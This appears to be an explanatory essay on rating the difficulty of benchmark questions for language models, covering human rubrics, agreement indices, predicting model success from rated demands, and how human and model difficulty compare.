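Reversals may not be common. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), Kordi, Nayak and colleagues used the results of thousands of models to estimate Rasch difficulties for six datasets, then divided each dataset into ten groups by difficulty. They tested Qwen3 models, whose results were not used in the estimates, and found that accuracy fell consistently from the easier groups to the harder ones. The overall order therefore held for new models. However, each group contained between about 76 and 1,200 questions, and averages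 over groups that large could hide many reversals.

### Ratings from people

To rate difficulty consistently, people need a *rubric*, which describes each level and usually gives examples. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how long and how unusual a task is. Each runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above, with three example questions per level. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate study and graduate study.

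One person's ratings could reflect a personal quirk, so researchers ask several people and measure how closely they agree. Zhou and colleagues used an index called r_WG:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance expected from random ratings)

Random ratings across six equally likely levels have a variance of (6² − 1)/12, or 2.92. Ratings of 2, 3 and 3 have a variance of 0.33 and an index of 0.89. Ratings of 1, 3 and 4 have an index of 0.20. Researchers generally consider an index above 0.7 good.

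Five people, all authors on the paper, rated 50 questions for each rubric, with three raters per question. Their agreement averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.70 for knowledge of the social sciences to 0.91 for several other rubrics. They then met to settle their differences. They attributed some disagreements to tiredness, unfamiliar English words, and questions beyond their expertise. Lack of expertise is likely to become a bigger problem as benchmarks get harder, because fewer people will understand the questions well enough to rate them.

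Agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are right, since raters can share a mistaken idea of what is hard. Zhou and colleagues meant each level to be solvable by about a tenth as many people as the level below. They based the levels on education statistics and their own judgement, and didn't check them by giving the questions to large groups of people.

### From rated demands to predictions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature* in 2024 by some of the same researchers, looked at whether models' errors fall where people expect them. Zhou and colleagues cite it for the observation that models can solve extremely hard college-level maths problems and still struggle with basic arithmetic. Those models are now several generations old, but the observation explains why the researchers wanted more than one scale of difficulty, since a single rating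 can't show that a question is hard for its arithmetic and easy for everything else.

The study applied the 18 rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 models, from Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. One person would have needed roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours to rate all the questions at the human raters' speed, so GPT-4o rated them, and the human ratings served as a check.

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, they take the questions on which no other demand is higher, plot the success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B's estimated ability in natural science knowledge is 4.3, and it answered 62% of the questions used for that estimate correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions to the test would lower the score to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3.

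This estimate uses only the model's own results, so adding other models to the study doesn't change it. Methods that look for patterns across many models are less stable. In the 2026 *Nature* version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues compare two earlier studies that used such methods. One found three underlying abilities in language models, while the other found only one.

The 18 abilities together form a profile. Knowledge mostly depended on a model's size, while models that write out a chain of thought were clearly better at quantitative and logical reasoning. The ratings also showed which abilities the benchmarks require. For example, a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required a good deal of other abilities.

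The researchers then trained a separate program for each model to predict which questions the model would get right, using only the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared it with two programs that used the text of the question. The table gives each program's AUROC, which measures how well it separated successes from failures (0.5 is chance), averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

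| Basis for the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Question text, fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Question text, averaged word representations | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The ratings did no better than the fine-tuned language model on familiar tasks. They did better on new tasks, and by a wider margin on new benchmarks, where predictions from word representations were no better than chance. This is good evidence that the ratings reflect some aspect of difficulty that carries over to unfamiliar questions.

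But the programs were tested on new questions for the same models. Each program learned from hundreds or thousands of its own model's successes and failures, so it could learn which demands make questions hard for that model. In the invented example, a program trained on the older models could learn that careful counting matters more than medical knowledge, and make good predictions even though the human ratings put the two questions in the wrong order. A new generation of models would need a newly trained program.

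Predictions also got worse for some of the strongest models. For o1, the AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, where GPT-4o's was 0.826. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the battery had too few very hard questions to challenge models like o1. This shortage also makes some of o1's ability estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, because they are above 5, where the battery has almost no questions. The scale has no upper limit, but people still have to write the questions for its higher levels. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric, from 5 to 10, for questions that reach the top of the first.

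### How well human and model difficulty match

Other researchers have compared human and model difficulty directly and often found a poor match. The largest comparison, by Kordi and colleagues, used between 4,354 and 5,870 models per dataset. On most datasets, they found little or no positive rank correlation between the Rasch difficulties and various human measures. The highest correlations were 0.56 for answer length on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps on GSM8K. But the correlation was −0.08 for the number of steps on MATH and −0.28 for answer length on MMLU-Pro.

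But most of these "human" measures aren't judgements of difficulty. A long answer may be easy to produce, and a school grade reflects when a topic is taught. Only the ARC science questions had expert ratings of difficulty, on a scale from 1 to 3, and these had a weak positive correlation with the Rasch estimates. The coarse scale may not explain why the correlation was weak. If a third of the questions were at each level, the correlation could be as high as 0.94, though the limit would be lower with uneven groups.

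Range restriction probably explains part of it, as it did for translation metrics. Questions within a dataset are usually similar in difficulty. If the correlation between human and model difficulty were 0.7 across a very mixed collection, it would be only about 0.37 in a dataset with two-fifths of the spread in difficulty. Zhou and colleagues mixed 20 benchmarks, which made useful predictions easier. The two studies can therefore both be right. People may be fairly good at telling primary school questions from graduate ones but poor at judging which of two primary school questions is harder.

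Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used a much better measure of human difficulty, based on players' results instead of ratings. They used 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*, in which players make words from seven letters and must include a particular one. For each of 2,710 answers, the data included how many of 10,000 players had found the word, although players could use hints.

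Across 39 configurations of models from three families, the correlations between human and model difficulty were 0.28 to 0.42. If both kinds of difficulty were roughly normally distributed, people and models would agree on which of two random words was harder about 59% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Between 83% and 91% of players found "data", "loll" and "acai", but the models missed them 94% to 98% of the time. Word length also affected the models far more than it affected people. The success rate of small models fell by a factor of up to 71 from short words to long ones, compared with 1.3 for people.

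The correlations were higher for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini than for the weaker Qwen3 models. Models may become more like people as they improve, but three model families and one word game are too little evidence to show this.

Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, studied a related problem, the marking of children's short answers, by combining 890 results from studies in which language models marked answers to the same ten test questions. How well human markers agreed with each other on a question had no detectable effect on how well the models agreed with the human marks. Some of the questions that people marked most consistently were among the hardest for models.

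This is weaker evidence about difficulty than it may seem, because agreement between markers differs from difficulty. People may agree easily on how to mark a very hard sum and disagree about a simple question with a vague marking guide. The study also had only ten questions, so human agreement took only ten values, however many models marked the answers. Even a plain correlation of 0.6 across ten questions would fall short of the usual 5% threshold for significance, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone unnoticed.

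### When a language model supplies the ratings

A scale is only independent of models if people apply it. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply theirs, so their ratings depend on one model's understanding of the questions. GPT-4o answered 71% of the battery correctly, which means it rated about 4,600 questions that it got wrong. A rater can often recognise a graduate chemistry problem without being able to solve it, but it is harder for that rater to judge whether the problem needs one clever step or twenty. Future benchmarks will contain more problems that the rater can't solve. The battery itself was not fully independent of models either, because the researchers left out benchmarks on which models at about GPT-4's level scored 75% or more.

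A model's rating may also partly reflect what is hard for that model. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions and then rate their own effort, ability and confidence, among other things. Ratings of effort and ability generally predicted a model's own failures better than its confidence did. Such ratings are useful for deciding when to trust the model, but they would be a poor fixed scale because another model would give different ones. Zhou and colleagues' rubrics should reduce this problem because they are based on what a task demands.

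The results show no obvious sign that using GPT-4o's ratings gave an advantage in predicting GPT-4o's own performance. With those ratings, GPT-4o was the easiest of the 15 models to predict on familiar tasks, with an AUROC of 0.882, but it was also the easiest for the two programs that didn't use them.

Agreement between GPT-4o and the human consensus, the main check on the ratings, averaged 0.86 on the r_WG index and ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across the rubrics. (These figures are called Spearman correlations in one passage of the preprint but are labelled r_WG in its results table.) This is good agreement by the usual standard, which is lenient. By the usual formula, two ratings one level apart have an index of 0.83, so GPT-4o could average 0.86 even if it were one level off on about four questions in five. Such errors would matter little for telling level 1 from level 4, but a lot for telling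 whether a new model's ability had risen from 4.3 to 4.8.

GPT-4o's 0.86 and the 0.83 agreement among people also don't show that GPT-4o is a better rater than a person. The people were compared with other individuals, while GPT-4o was compared with a consensus after discussion had removed some of the noise.

For now, the scale stays fixed because the researchers used a single dated snapshot of GPT-4o. *Scales++* (2025), which uses 16 of the scales to help choose smaller sets of test questions, also used GPT-4o for the ratings. Zhou and colleagues expect better models to give better ratings, but switching models could move questions up or down the scale, much as a new judge can change the scores of old answers. They could measure the change by having both models rate the same questions. They could then recalculate every tested model's abilities from its saved results.

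They would also need a new comparison with people, especially at the top of the scale. The original sample guaranteed only three questions at each level of a rubric, which is too few to show how reliable the ratings are at level 5. At the first raters' speed, repeating the whole check would take about 27 to 54 hours, plus discussion time. That is little time for a widely used scale, although raters who understand the hardest questions may be difficult to find.
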